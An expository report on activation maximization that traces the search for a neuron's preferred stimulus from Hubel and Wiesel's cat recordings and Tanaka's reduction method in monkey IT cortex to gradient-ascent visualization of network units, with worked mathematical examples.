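# Activation maximization and the search for a neuron's preferred stimulus

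## What a preferred stimulus is, in a neuron and in a network unit

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a unit in a trained artificial neural network responds to. A unit is one artificial neuron, or a set of identical copies of one, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The researcher picks a unit and computes the input that makes its activation as large as possible. If the network classifies photographs, this input is an image, which people can examine for clues to what the unit detects.

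Physiologists were asking a similar question decades before anyone could train such networks. They describe a neuron in the visual system by its preferred stimulus, the one that makes it respond most among those they tried. The question became standard after experiments on cats that began in Baltimore in 1958.

### Spots, slits and the cat's visual cortex

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its response is usually measured as its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A visual neuron's firing depends on only a small part of the scene. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence its firing. In the early 1950s Stephen Kuffler had mapped the receptive fields of the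 cells that carry signals out of the cat's eye and found that they were concentric. In some cells, light in the centre excited the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibited it, and in others the effects were reversed. The best stimulus for a cell with an excitatory centre was therefore a spot that just filled the centre, and uniform light had much less effect.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who worked in Kuffler's laboratory, planned to extend this mapping to the brain. They recorded from the striate cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, in anaesthetized cats. They used the stimuli that had worked in the retina: spots of light, rings, and black dots glued to glass slides. For about a month the cells barely responded. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) described the unusually stable, nine-hour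 recording of a single cell that changed this. They made no progress for the first three or four hours. Then, as they slid one of the glass slides into the projecting instrument, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the black dot, and it fired only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of orientations.

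Hubel and Wiesel took months to convince themselves that they were not looking at an optical artefact. They were persuaded when they found several cells in a row along one electrode track, each with a different best orientation. They reported the work in their first joint paper, *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959). According to *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016), a history of this research, the idea of orientation selectivity guided their later work.

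By 1962 they had a sample of 303 cells from forty cats, and they sorted it into two classes. They called 233 of the cells simple. Small spots of light were enough to map such a cell's receptive field, which consisted of excitatory and inhibitory strips lying side by side, and from the map one could work out the best stimulus: for a cell with an excitatory central strip, a slit of light that covered the strip without spilling over its flanks. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells were complex, and for these the map was no help. One of them ignored round spots of every size. Hubel and Wiesel tried many shapes on it before they found that a narrow horizontal slit made it fire, almost wherever in the receptive field the slit fell. So the preferred stimulus of a simple cell could be deduced, while that of a complex cell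 had to be hunted for. (The count is rougher than it looks. They had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they allowed that some of these might have turned out complex on closer study.)

In primates, the striate cortex is called V1. It is the start of the ventral stream, a chain of areas that continues through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT) and supports object recognition. Along this stream, receptive fields get larger and the stimuli that drive a neuron best get more complex, from edges in V1 to whole objects such as faces in IT.

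### Barlow's neuron doctrine

The British physiologist Horace Barlow gave a reason why the best stimulus for one cell among many millions should matter. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues had reported that the frog's retina contains five classes of output cell, each responsive to its own specific pattern in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that neither he nor Keffer Hartline, who had also recorded from these cells, believed much of this at first. But he came to treat the cells as performing what engineers then called feature extraction, a first step in recognizing a pattern.

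Barlow turned the idea into a general position in his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?*, which sets out five "dogmas". The first, given in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, not at a larger or smaller scale. The second is that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that experience and development fit each neuron's "trigger feature" to patterns that recur in the input. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for. The fifth is that a high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

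The last two dogmas make the preferred stimulus important. If a neuron stands for one thing, and its firing rate rises with the certainty that the thing is present, then the stimulus that makes it fire fastest is the clearest example of that thing, and finding that stimulus comes close to finding the neuron's meaning. Without these dogmas, the best stimulus is only the peak of a response function, and weaker responses may matter as much. Barlow offered the dogmas as propositions to be argued over (his title ends in a question mark), but they set a research programme. *The neuron doctrine of binocular rivalry* (2013), a chapter on what happens when the two eyes receive conflicting pictures, describes the search for neurons whose firing correlates with particular percepts as the "holy grail" of neurophysiologists ever since.

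### Layers, channels and activations

Much of the work on the preferred stimuli of artificial units has used convolutional networks trained to classify images. These networks receive an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, one per colour. The first layer of units takes these numbers as input, the second layer takes the outputs of the first, and so on up to a last layer that has one unit for each category the network can assign. A unit in a convolutional layer multiplies each number in a small patch of the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

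A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. A unit that detects vertical edges in the top left corner has a copy at every other position, and the copies together make up a channel. A channel produces a map of activations, which can be reduced to one number by taking the value at one position or the average over the map. This report uses "unit" for either a single artificial neuron or a channel.

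The concept of a receptive field carries over directly from neurons to network units. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input image that can change its activation. It is a few pixels across in the first layer, grows with each layer, and usually covers the whole image in the last layers.

### The definition, and the set it depends on

With a neuron's response and a unit's activation both written as a function $f$ of the stimulus $x$, the preferred stimulus is

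$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x),$$

the member of the permitted set $X$ for which $f$ is largest. For a neuron, $f(x)$ is the average firing rate over repeated presentations of $x$. For a unit it is the activation, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, write the same expression with the network's weights as fixed parameters. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone; activation maximization adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone.

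The preferred stimulus depends heavily on $X$, the set of allowed images. The simplest example is a cell whose response is a weighted sum of the light at each point, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with $x$ measured as the difference from a grey background. Without a limit on $x$ there is no maximum, since doubling the contrast doubles the response. If $X$ contains only images whose overall contrast $\lVert x \rVert$ is at most $c$, then $w \cdot x \le c \lVert w \rVert$, with equality only when $x$ is $w$ scaled to contrast $c$. The best image is therefore a picture of the cell's own weights. That is roughly why Hubel and Wiesel could read a simple cell's best stimulus off its map, but could not do so for complex cells, whose responses no single weighted sum describes.

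Adding stimuli to $X$ can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so a preferred stimulus is always provisional. The cell of 1958 is the clearest example. It had no clear preferred stimulus among spots and rings, and the line that made it fire got into the set by accident. Hubel gives other examples. Perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of cells in the striate cortex respond best to a line of limited length, and some of these do not respond at all to a very long one, so an experimenter with only long lines would classify them as unresponsive. In the monkey, some cells may respond to red lines but not to white ones.

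*Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) estimates how far a realistic set of images falls short, using network units as stand-ins for neurons. A typical recording experiment shows between 100 and 10,000 images. For samples of that size, Xiao and Kreiman calculated the highest expected activation as a fraction of the highest produced by any of the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The fraction was well below 1, and they concluded that typical experiments probably miss the stimuli a neuron responds to most. How well this result carries over depends on how closely network units resemble neurons, and they acknowledge that the resemblance is only approximate. Even so, a limited sample can only underestimate a neuron's highest response, because the sample's maximum can't exceed that of the set it comes from.

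If $X$ includes every possible grid of pixels, the image that maximizes a network unit's response is often a speckled pattern that means nothing to a human viewer, so in practice people restrict $X$ again, to images that look more or less natural. Also, $x^*$ need not be unique. A complex cell responds about equally to the same line at any position in its receptive field, and a method that returns only one image misses the others that do about as well.

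### What an experimenter can do to each

The definition is the same for a neuron and a unit, but the methods for finding $x^*$ are very different. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, lists the advantages of working on artificial networks in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He says at the outset that he knows little neuroscience, and physiologists' own experience illustrates some of his points better.

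The first difference is that a neuron can be studied only until the recording ends, after which no laboratory can go back to it. Hubel's nine-hour recording from one cell was remarkably long. A network is a file that anyone can copy, so Olah and his collaborators can all examine the same unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, which they know as a car detector. Neurons also tire under repeated stimulation, and the recording adds noise, so a physiologist has to show each stimulus several times and average the responses. A unit returns the same activation for the same image every time. One can also record every unit in a network for millions of images, whereas in the 1950s the 900 or so cells that Vernon Mountcastle had recorded from the touch areas of the cortex struck Hubel as an astronomical number.

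Every connection in a network, and its strength, can also be inspected. In 1981, more than twenty years after the discovery of orientation selectivity, Hubel said the exact connections behind it were still unknown, though plausible circuits were easy to think of. A network also has fewer distinct neurons to study, because copies of a neuron within a channel share their weights. By Olah's figures, human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones on a generous count.

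For activation maximization, the decisive difference between a neuron and a network unit is the gradient, a list of how much the activation would change if each pixel value went up slightly. A network's weights are all known, so a computer can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass, change the image a little in the direction that increases the activation, and repeat (gradient ascent). Xiao and Kreiman point out that no such gradient is available from a brain, where neither the connections nor their strengths are known. Estimating it by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring the firing rate would be slow. CaffeNet, a network often used in this work, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 values. For an image of that size, at one presentation a second and with no repeats to average out the noise, a single estimate would take about 43 hours, and the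 search needs a new one at every step.

Olah argues for optimizing the input mainly because it separates cause from correlation. A unit that responds strongly to photographs of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an ear, the way fur parts, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. If one starts from random noise and changes only what raises the activation, the features in the final image are there because they raised it. This is an advantage over sorting through photographs, though he cautions that the constraints that make the image legible also add things to it. He is more doubtful about using a network trained to imitate a living neuron to find the neuron's preferred stimulus, since the image may contain features that excite the network but not the neuron.

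### Whether one method descends from the other

The two practices are very similar, but there is less evidence than one might expect that the computer scientists took theirs from the physiologists. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly trace the method to neuroscience. Their survey begins with the study of preferred stimuli in neurons, describes the Hubel and Wiesel experiment, and then introduces the network method with the word "similarly". (Their account says that the two men showed the cat a variety of images and found that edges worked best, but omits the month of failure and the slide.) The survey credits the optimization problem and the name activation maximization to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues. Because the survey was written ten years after that report, the parallel it draws is evidence of how the field came to see itself, but only weak evidence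 of what the inventors had in mind.

Olah's note traces no such line, and presents input optimization as a tool that network researchers already have. It mentions that neuroscientists have recently been trying to develop something similar, and their effort is well documented. Xiao and Kreiman cite Hubel and Wiesel for the question of what drives a neuron and the machine-learning papers for the method of optimizing an image. They say they aim to bring tools developed for networks to the study of biological neurons. So the borrowing that the papers show is by neuroscience from network research.

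## Finding preferred stimuli in monkey visual cortex before deep networks

Physiologists spent about fifty years looking for the preferred stimuli of living neurons before neural network research had any methods to offer them. They had the most trouble in IT, at the far end of the ventral stream. A line at some orientation is usually a good first guess for a V1 neuron, but nobody knew what to guess in IT, so what experimenters found there depended largely on how they chose candidate stimuli. At first they held up objects and cutouts by hand. Later they took apart the most effective object to see which piece of it mattered. Starting in 1974, a smaller number of experimenters had a computer change the stimulus according to the neuron's response.

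### Objects held up by hand

A monkey that has lost inferotemporal cortex (IT) on both sides of the brain still sees sharply, but it has great difficulty learning to tell things apart by sight. Its learning by touch, hearing, taste and smell is unaffected. This made IT an obvious place to record from. *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (1972) was the first full account. In it, Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender recorded from 263 neurons in and just behind IT in seventeen macaques. They anaesthetized and paralysed each animal to keep its eyes still, and placed a screen covering about 70 degrees of its visual field. They projected slits of light onto the screen, usually one degree wide, or moved cardboard cutouts across the back of it to cast shadows, and listened to the neuron's firing over a loudspeaker. The median receptive field in IT proper covered 409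 square degrees, while the same equipment gave fields of under one square degree for some neurons in V1.

Gross and colleagues had found no light stimulus that would drive one neuron. Then someone waved a hand at the screen, and the neuron fired vigorously. They spent the next twelve hours testing paper cutouts on it. The cutouts' ranking by response matched how similar the experimenters judged them to be to the shadow of a monkey's hand, but it matched no simple physical measure. Cutouts with fingers pointing up or sideways, as a monkey usually sees its own, drove the neuron well, but those with fingers pointing down drew very little response. A short 1969 paper had already reported the first known neuron of this kind.

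The hand and colour both entered the stimulus set by accident, like Hubel and Wiesel's glass slide. Gross and colleagues hadn't planned to test colour until a neuron that did not respond to any of the standard stimuli responded strongly to some coloured slides. They then used coloured light regularly, but they had not tested it on the neurons recorded earlier. The group dropped other stimuli for reasons that had little to do with the neurons being recorded. Circles and rectangles of light had worked poorly in the early animals, so the group soon stopped using them systematically, though a few IT neurons seemed to respond best to a circle or a square. Checkerboards drove several neurons well, but the group stopped using them too because they made it hard to tell where a receptive field ended.

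Time also limited the search. Most neurons responded less and less if the same stimulus was repeated within five seconds, and some in IT needed intervals of more than fifteen. At one presentation every fifteen seconds, twelve hours allow 2,880 presentations, or 288 different cutouts if each appears ten times. The neurons also nearly stopped firing whenever the anaesthetized brain went into slow, synchronous activity, and the experimenters had to rouse the animal with sounds, smells or touch before continuing.

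Gross and colleagues called their set of frequently used stimuli "impoverished". Of the 128 neurons that responded to dark shapes, about 50 fired best to a rectangle. For the rest, the best stimulus they found was a more complex shape. Many neurons' responses seemed to depend little on a stimulus's length, width or orientation. The researchers suggested that these neurons might be unselective, or that each might have a very specific trigger feature they had not presented, but they could not tell which from their data.

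Twelve years later, a group that again included Gross tested every neuron with a fixed set of stimuli instead of improvising. Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*, used bars and edges of many sizes, in at least four orientations and four colours, and then fourteen solid objects. The objects were plastic models of a head, a hand, an apple, a banana, a flower, a snake and a spider, plus a furry monkey doll and brushes in six colours. The group chose some of them because monkeys desire or fear them, and the brushes because brushes had worked before. The survey was systematic, but its stimuli were still the guesses of people who had recorded in IT for years. When a neuron responded to some objects more than others, a computer presented photographs, cutouts and scrambled versions of the most effective object in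 random order to find out which of its features mattered.

Desimone and colleagues studied 151 neurons in three monkeys. Of these, 41 gave no response or one too weak to study, and another 44 responded about equally to every stimulus. The other 66 were selective, but for 28 of these they could not work out which property of the effective objects drove the response. Only five neurons appeared to be selective for a specific kind of object, two for hands and three for faces. One of the hand neurons responded to hands in any orientation and to a plain white cutout of a hand, but it stopped responding when the gaps between the fingers were filled in.

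Face neurons were concentrated elsewhere, in a small zone deep in the superior temporal sulcus, a fold that borders IT. There, 17 of 50 neurons responded strongly to the model face and weakly or not at all to any other stimulus. Removing the eyes, the snout or the colour from a photograph of a monkey's face cut one typical neuron's response by about 40 per cent, and rearranging the face's parts nearly eliminated it. Desimone and colleagues ruled out general excitement as the explanation because the snake and the spider, which had alarmed the monkeys in their home cages, did not drive these neurons.

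Experimenters could not rule out a better stimulus that was missing from their set. A neuron counted as face-selective if it responded more to a face than to thirteen other objects, a collection of bars, and then altered versions of faces. Another 33 neurons in the same zone responded well to none of the stimuli, and may have preferred something that was not tested. In the wider survey, 14 of the shape-selective neurons would have counted as unresponsive if the experimenters had tested only bars and edges. Desimone and colleagues considered whether the hand-selective neurons might be responding to curved spokes at a certain spacing rather than to a hand as such. They concluded that "hand" was the best description for the time being, but that a simpler one might turn up.

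The shortfall that Xiao and Kreiman (2020) found with small image sets in *XDream*, testing network units, shrinks only slowly as the set grows. For a unit trained to detect goldfish, the best of 10,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet gave an activation of 30.67, while the best in the whole collection gave 40.55. Across units, the highest activation grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, so each tenfold increase in that number added about the same small amount. In the late layers, photographs drawn from only ten categories did clearly worse than the same number drawn from all thousand. Desimone's fourteen objects covered nine categories, since six of them were brushes. An experienced physiologist does better than chance, and Xiao and Kreiman grant that good intuition can improve the search. But intuition helps only when it is right, and people had the least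 to base it on in IT.

### Tanaka's reduction method

A neuron that responds to a brush may be responding to only some of the brush's many properties. Gross's laboratory tried to avoid this problem by building shapes from simple elements, which were circles with a set number of evenly spaced bumps of a given height. Adding enough of these patterns together can produce any outline, so a neuron's responses to the simple patterns might predict its response to any other outline. Some IT neurons did respond to a particular range of bump numbers. But according to Tanaka's (1996) review, *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, the approach failed because the response to a compound outline was far from the sum of the responses to its components.

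Keiji Tanaka's laboratory at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, instead started with whole objects and simplified them. Kobatake and Tanaka (1994), in *Neuronal selectivities to complex object features in the ventral visual pathway*, applied this method to neurons in V2, V4 and the posterior and anterior parts of IT in anaesthetized macaques. The experimenter first shows the neuron many three-dimensional models of animals and plants from different sides and at different angles. The experimenter then films the effective ones with a video camera, shows the images on a monitor, and picks the one that evokes the strongest response. A computer simplifies this image step by step while the experimenter continues to record from the neuron. If the response stays high, the experimenter keeps the simplification, and if it drops, the experimenter undoes it and tries another. The simplest image that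 still produces the maximal response is the neuron's critical feature. In one case, the starting image was a water bottle and the critical feature was an upright ellipse with a projection pointing down from it.

Tanaka's clearest published case is a neuron that responded best to a model of a pear. The reduction ended with a rounded body that had a rounded head sticking out towards ten o'clock, joined by a smooth, concave neck. He then altered this shape to check which parts of it were needed:

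| Change to the reduced pear | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Body alone, or head alone | No response |
| Square head instead of a round one | No response |
| Body cut in half | Down 51% |
| Neck with sharp corners | Down 78% |
| Straight neck | Down 85% |
| Upper right or lower left contour alone | No response |
| Different width or length of the projection | Little change |

The response therefore depended on the head, neck and body together. Calling this neuron a pear detector would be wrong, since the shape that drives it lacks a pear's colour, stalk and skin, and "responds to curves" would be too broad, since neither contour alone produced a response. After finding the critical features of hundreds of IT neurons, Tanaka concluded that most require a moderately complex feature, one more complex than an orientation, a size or a colour but simpler than a natural object. Representing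 one object would take the combined activity of several such neurons.

To see how much a conventional stimulus set would have shown, Kobatake and Tanaka compared each neuron's response to its critical feature with its responses to 32 simple stimuli, 16 bars and 16 coloured squares. Most neurons in anterior IT gave little or no response to any of the 32. Some neurons in V4 and posterior IT behaved the same way, while others responded fully to a plain bar or square.

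Not everyone agrees that IT neurons are tuned to features smaller than objects. *Invariant visual object recognition*, a modelling paper, lists as a key property of IT that many neurons respond to whole objects but not to the parts shown separately or scrambled. The face neurons reported in 1984 fit that description. But the scrambling test is weaker evidence for whole-object tuning than it seems, because cutting up a picture also destroys any moderately complex feature that a cut runs through. Tanaka's pear neuron would stop responding to a scrambled pear, just as a true pear detector would. The reduction method tells the two apart because it removes most of the object and leaves the feature intact.

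#### Why the order of the steps matters

The reduction never returns to an image it has abandoned, so its result can depend on the order in which the experimenter simplifies the image. Suppose that a neuron fires at its maximum to any picture that contains either a disc with a stem or a patch of stripes, and that the best object has all three. An experimenter who removes the stripes first sees no change, then finds that removing the disc or the stem makes the response collapse, and concludes that the critical feature is a disc with a stem. Another experimenter removes the disc and then the stem, sees no change either time, and concludes that the critical feature is the stripes. Both followed the procedure correctly, but each found only one of the neuron's two sufficient stimuli.

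Suppression creates a different problem, because it can make an unnecessary feature look essential. Tanaka's laboratory often found that the response grew as the image became simpler, in part because the simplification had removed something that inhibited the neuron. Suppose a disc adds 100 spikes per second to a neuron's response, a bar adds 50 and a textured background subtracts 50, and the neuron cannot fire faster than 100. The full picture gives 100. Removing the bar first lowers the rate to 50, so the bar looks essential. If the texture is removed first, the bar can then be removed and the disc alone still gives 100. Testing the bar again after removing the texture would correct the mistake, but that takes more presentations, and the recording may fail at any moment.

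Trying every combination of parts would remove the dependence on order, but a picture with ten removable parts has 1,024 combinations. Averaging over ten repetitions of each, as Tanaka did in the bottle experiment, would take 10,240 presentations, or nearly three hours at one per second. The experimenter would still have to decide what counts as a part. Replacing the head of a pear with a circle is an obvious simplification to a person, but there may be others that no person would think of.

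The method is also limited by the starting object. Because it mostly removes or simplifies parts of that object, it cannot find a feature that the object did not contain in some form. The critical feature is the simplest stimulus that keeps the response as high as it was for the best image seen so far. It may not be the preferred stimulus, because a stimulus very different from the pear may drive the same neuron harder.

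Critical features are still not arbitrary. Neurons that responded best to the same object usually had different critical features, so the object did not determine the result. Neighbouring neurons, however, often shared a preference. After finding one neuron's critical feature, Tanaka's group moved the electrode vertically through the cortex and tested other neurons with that feature, rotated versions of it and some control images. Neurons through nearly the whole depth of the cortex responded to the feature or to something related. When the electrode ran obliquely, the shared response extended over only about 400 micrometres on average. Several studies that used fixed sets of arbitrary objects had not found this similarity between neighbours. The reduced images evidently reflected something about the tissue, although the result does not show that they were the best possible stimuli for it.

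The method tests each neuron with a different set of images, so it is poorly suited to comparing neurons. To find out whether IT as a whole represents categories of objects, Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, used a fixed set of 1,084 images instead. He recorded from one or two neurons at a time over several months, collecting responses to all of the images from 674 neurons in two monkeys. Images from the same category tended to evoke similar patterns of activity across these neurons. He could not have found this from any single neuron's critical feature.

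### Letting the response choose the next stimulus

In both of these methods a person decides what to show next. In a closed-loop search a rule decides, using the responses recorded so far. Erich Harth and Evangelia Tzanakou published the earliest well-known rule, which they called Alopex, in 1974. The stimulus is a grid of light intensities. All of them change a little at random between one presentation and the next, and the neuron's firing rate changes too. If $x_j$ is the intensity at point $j$, $\Delta x_j$ its last change and $\Delta R$ the last change in the response, then the next intensity is

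$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \gamma\,\Delta x_j\,\Delta R + \epsilon_j,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the step and $\epsilon_j$ is fresh random noise. Say that one point got brighter, another got darker, and the firing rate went up. The rule makes the first point brighter still and the second darker still. If the firing rate went down, it reverses both changes. Most points get credit or blame that they don't deserve on any single trial, since they all changed together. Over many trials the undeserved part averages out.

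The averaging leaves a quantity proportional to the gradient, which a computer can calculate for a network unit in one backward pass. For small independent changes of typical size $\sigma$, the response changes by about $\Delta R \approx \sum_k g_k\,\Delta x_k$, where $g_k$ is the slope of the response at point $k$. Multiplying by $\Delta x_j$ and averaging removes every term except the one for point $j$, which gives $\sigma^2 g_j$. So Alopex follows the same gradient as gradient ascent, but uses only a rough estimate of it.

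Changing all the points together helps greatly when the neuron's own variability is the main source of error. With 256 points and 256 presentations, testing one point at a time measures each point once, whereas changing them together makes each presentation informative about every point. The changes at the other points also act as noise, however, so if all $N$ points matter equally, an estimate from $T$ presentations stands out from chance by a factor of only about $\sqrt{T/N}$. Reaching a factor of two on a 16-by-16 grid takes 1,024 presentations, or about 17 minutes at one per second. Alopex can begin improving the stimulus before it has a good estimate, but the number of presentations needed still made a photograph-sized grid infeasible.

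In 2001 Peter Földiák worked on optimizing stimuli for neurons in the primary visual cortex, where a search over points of light is most likely to succeed. A simple cell responds to a weighted sum of the light, so almost any random pattern changes its firing a little and indicates how to adjust the stimulus. Complex cells are harder because, in the standard model, their response is the sum of two squared weighted sums, which has zero slope in every direction at a blank grey screen. The search has to move away from grey by chance before it has a slope to follow. For an IT neuron that responds to almost no pattern of dots, the slope is zero over most of the space of patterns. Xiao and Kreiman found the same division in network units. Their search over raw pixel values did as well as their other versions for units in an early layer, but poorly for units in most higher layers.

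A grid of points can represent every image of its size, so the experimenter's guesses hardly restrict the answer, but there are too many images to search effectively. Several groups instead used genetic algorithms to search a much smaller space of shapes, because these algorithms can cross regions where the neuron's response barely changes. Each stimulus is a shape described by a list of numbers, such as the positions of its corners, the curvature of its edges and the thickness of its limbs. The first generation of shapes is random.

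1. Score. The neuron sees every shape several times in random order, and the average firing rate is the shape's score.
2. Select. The program picks parents for the next generation, with a higher chance for higher scores. If four shapes score 2, 5, 12 and 30 spikes per second and the chances are proportional to the scores, the best one gets 61 per cent of the places and the worst 4 per cent.
3. Mutate. The program copies a parent and alters a few of its numbers slightly, so that a limb bends or a corner gets sharper.
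4. Recombine. It takes some of the numbers from one parent and the others from a second parent, which can put the effective corner of one shape onto the effective body of another.
5. Show again. The offspring, often together with some of the old winners and a few new random shapes, form the next generation.

Mutation makes small changes to a good shape, and recombination can make larger ones. The search deliberately keeps some weak shapes, because a population descended entirely from one early winner can only refine that winner. Noise makes this worse, because a shape that scores high by luck leaves many descendants before a second test corrects its score. Running the search twice from unrelated random starts is a useful check. If both runs arrive at the same kind of shape, the result is probably not due to the initial shapes or a lucky score.

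A search with 50 shapes per generation, each shown five times, takes 250 presentations, or a little over four minutes at one per second. An hour is enough for 14 generations and 700 shapes, fifty times the number of objects Desimone used. After the first generation, the neuron's responses influence almost all the shapes. Gross's neurons needed intervals of five seconds or more, so an hour would not be enough for three generations with them.

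Yamane and colleagues used this kind of search in IT in *A Neural Code for Three-Dimensional Object Shape in Macaque Inferotemporal Cortex* (2008). Besides evolving three-dimensional shapes that drove the neurons strongly, they used the responses to fit models of the neurons' tuning. They found that many neurons responded to particular arrangements of surface fragments with specific orientations and curvatures. Carlson and colleagues, in *A Sparse Object Coding Scheme in Area V4* (2011), evolved outlines for neurons in V4, where others had used fixed sets of curved shapes. The neurons strongly favoured outlines with sharp convex or concave curves. A fixed set can point to the same preference only if it includes enough sharp curves, whereas an evolving set gains more of them when the neuron responds to them.

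The search can only find properties that the list of numbers can express, so whoever designs the list limits what can evolve. The 1984 survey suggests what a search over shapes alone would miss. Of its 66 selective neurons, 10 were selective for colour, including one that responded only to red and white together. Four, including one of the colour-selective neurons, did not respond to any bars but did respond to random dots or patches of artificial fur. A search over shapes would have returned a best shape for each of these neurons without showing that colour or texture mattered.

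More recent recordings suggest that this is a general problem. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, recorded from 128 sites in V1/V2, V4 and IT in two monkeys and showed them 754 images, including photographs and artificial stimuli such as gratings, spirals and curved outlines. For each site they subtracted the highest response to any artificial image from the highest response to any photograph, in units of the site's standard deviation. The median difference favoured photographs in every area. It was 0.70 in V1/V2, 0.93 in V4 and 1.25 in IT in one monkey, and 0.80, 0.59 and 1.07 in the other. Comparing maxima favours the larger or more varied group of images, so the exact sizes don't mean much. But the difference appeared even in V1/V2, where gratings and lines are the classic stimuli, and it was larger in IT than in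 V1/V2 in both animals. Rose and colleagues then evolved images for the same sites through a generator trained on photographs, so no experimenter had to write the list of numbers by hand.

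## The first pictures of network units, by gradient ascent and deconvolution

Network researchers never had to estimate a gradient from noisy spike counts, yet until 2009 those who wanted to see what a network had learned mostly looked only at its first layer. Each weight of a first-layer unit applies to one pixel, so the weights form a small picture, called a filter. In the second and third layers, the weights apply to the outputs of other units, so they don't form a picture. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a 2009 technical report from the University of Montreal, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues looked for a way to draw these higher units too.

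### The 2009 procedure

The simplest approach is to search a dataset for the examples that activate a unit most. Erhan and colleagues saw that this leaves open how many examples to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each one matters. But nothing requires the input to come from a dataset. They looked instead for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} f(x),$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$, the norm of the image, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. They set $\rho$ to the average norm of the images in the dataset. The search goes as follows.

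1. Fix the trained weights and choose a unit.
2. Start from noise, with each pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1.
3. Run the image forward through the network to get $f(x)$, then run one backward pass to get the gradient $\partial f/\partial x$.
4. Take a small step of size $\eta$ uphill: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial f/\partial x$.
5. Rescale $x$ so that its norm is $\rho$ again.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the activation has almost stopped rising.

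They ran this from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. They did not force the final pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. Doing so on images of digits made the results worse.

A unit with only two inputs shows what the steps do. Let its response be $r = \max(0, w \cdot x - b)$ with weights $w = (3, 4)$ and threshold $b = 2$, and hold the norm of $x$ at 1. Wherever the weighted sum exceeds 2, the gradient is simply $(3, 4)$. Start at $x = (1, 0)$, where $r = 1$, and take steps of size 0.1. The first step leads to $(1.3, 0.4)$, which has norm 1.36, and rescaling brings it back to $(0.956, 0.294)$. The response there is 2.04. After two more steps it is 2.56, then 2.80. The search comes to rest when a step only lengthens $x$ and the rescaling exactly undoes it, which happens when $x$ points the same way as $w$. Since $w$ has norm 5, that point is

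$$x^* = (3/5,\ 4/5) = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad r = 3(0.6) + 4(0.8) - 2 = 3.$$

As for any weighted sum, the best input is a copy of the weights scaled to the limit.

The result depends on where the search starts. At $(-1, 0)$ the weighted sum is $-3$ and the response is 0. Small changes leave the response at 0, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A search on a complex cell has the same problem if it starts from a blank grey screen. Erhan and colleagues avoided the problem at the unit itself by maximizing its total input, here $w \cdot x - b$, whose gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere.

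Without the norm limit, this unit's response has no maximum either. Stretching the best input to $t$ times its length gives $r = 5t - 2$, so the threshold only delays the growth. If $\rho$ is 0.4 or less, the response is zero for every allowed input, and the unit would appear to have no preferred stimulus.

### Why the best stimulus lies at the limit

In the example, the best input uses all the contrast that the limit allows. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, restate their 2008 theorem, which extends this result to a large class of feedforward networks. The theorem requires that every unit's output rise with its total input, that no layer have more units than the layer below it, and that the weights between layers be non-degenerate, meaning that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the weights of others in its layer.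 Under these conditions, the stimulus that evokes the strongest response always lies on the boundary of the set of permitted stimuli.

The reason is visible in the formula for the gradient. For a neuron with weights $w$ that sits above $n$ layers,

$$\nabla f(x) = g'\, W_1^{\top} D_1 W_2^{\top} D_2 \cdots W_n^{\top} D_n\, w,$$

where $W_k$ holds the weights into layer $k$, $D_k$ the slopes of that layer's input-output curves, and $g'$ the slope of the neuron's own curve. Positive slopes cannot turn a non-zero vector into zero. Under the other two conditions, neither can the weight matrices. So the gradient is never zero, whereas at a peak in the interior it would have to be. If the limit is on the sum of squared pixel values, the best stimulus must be one with the greatest permitted contrast, and an experimenter can skip all the weaker ones.

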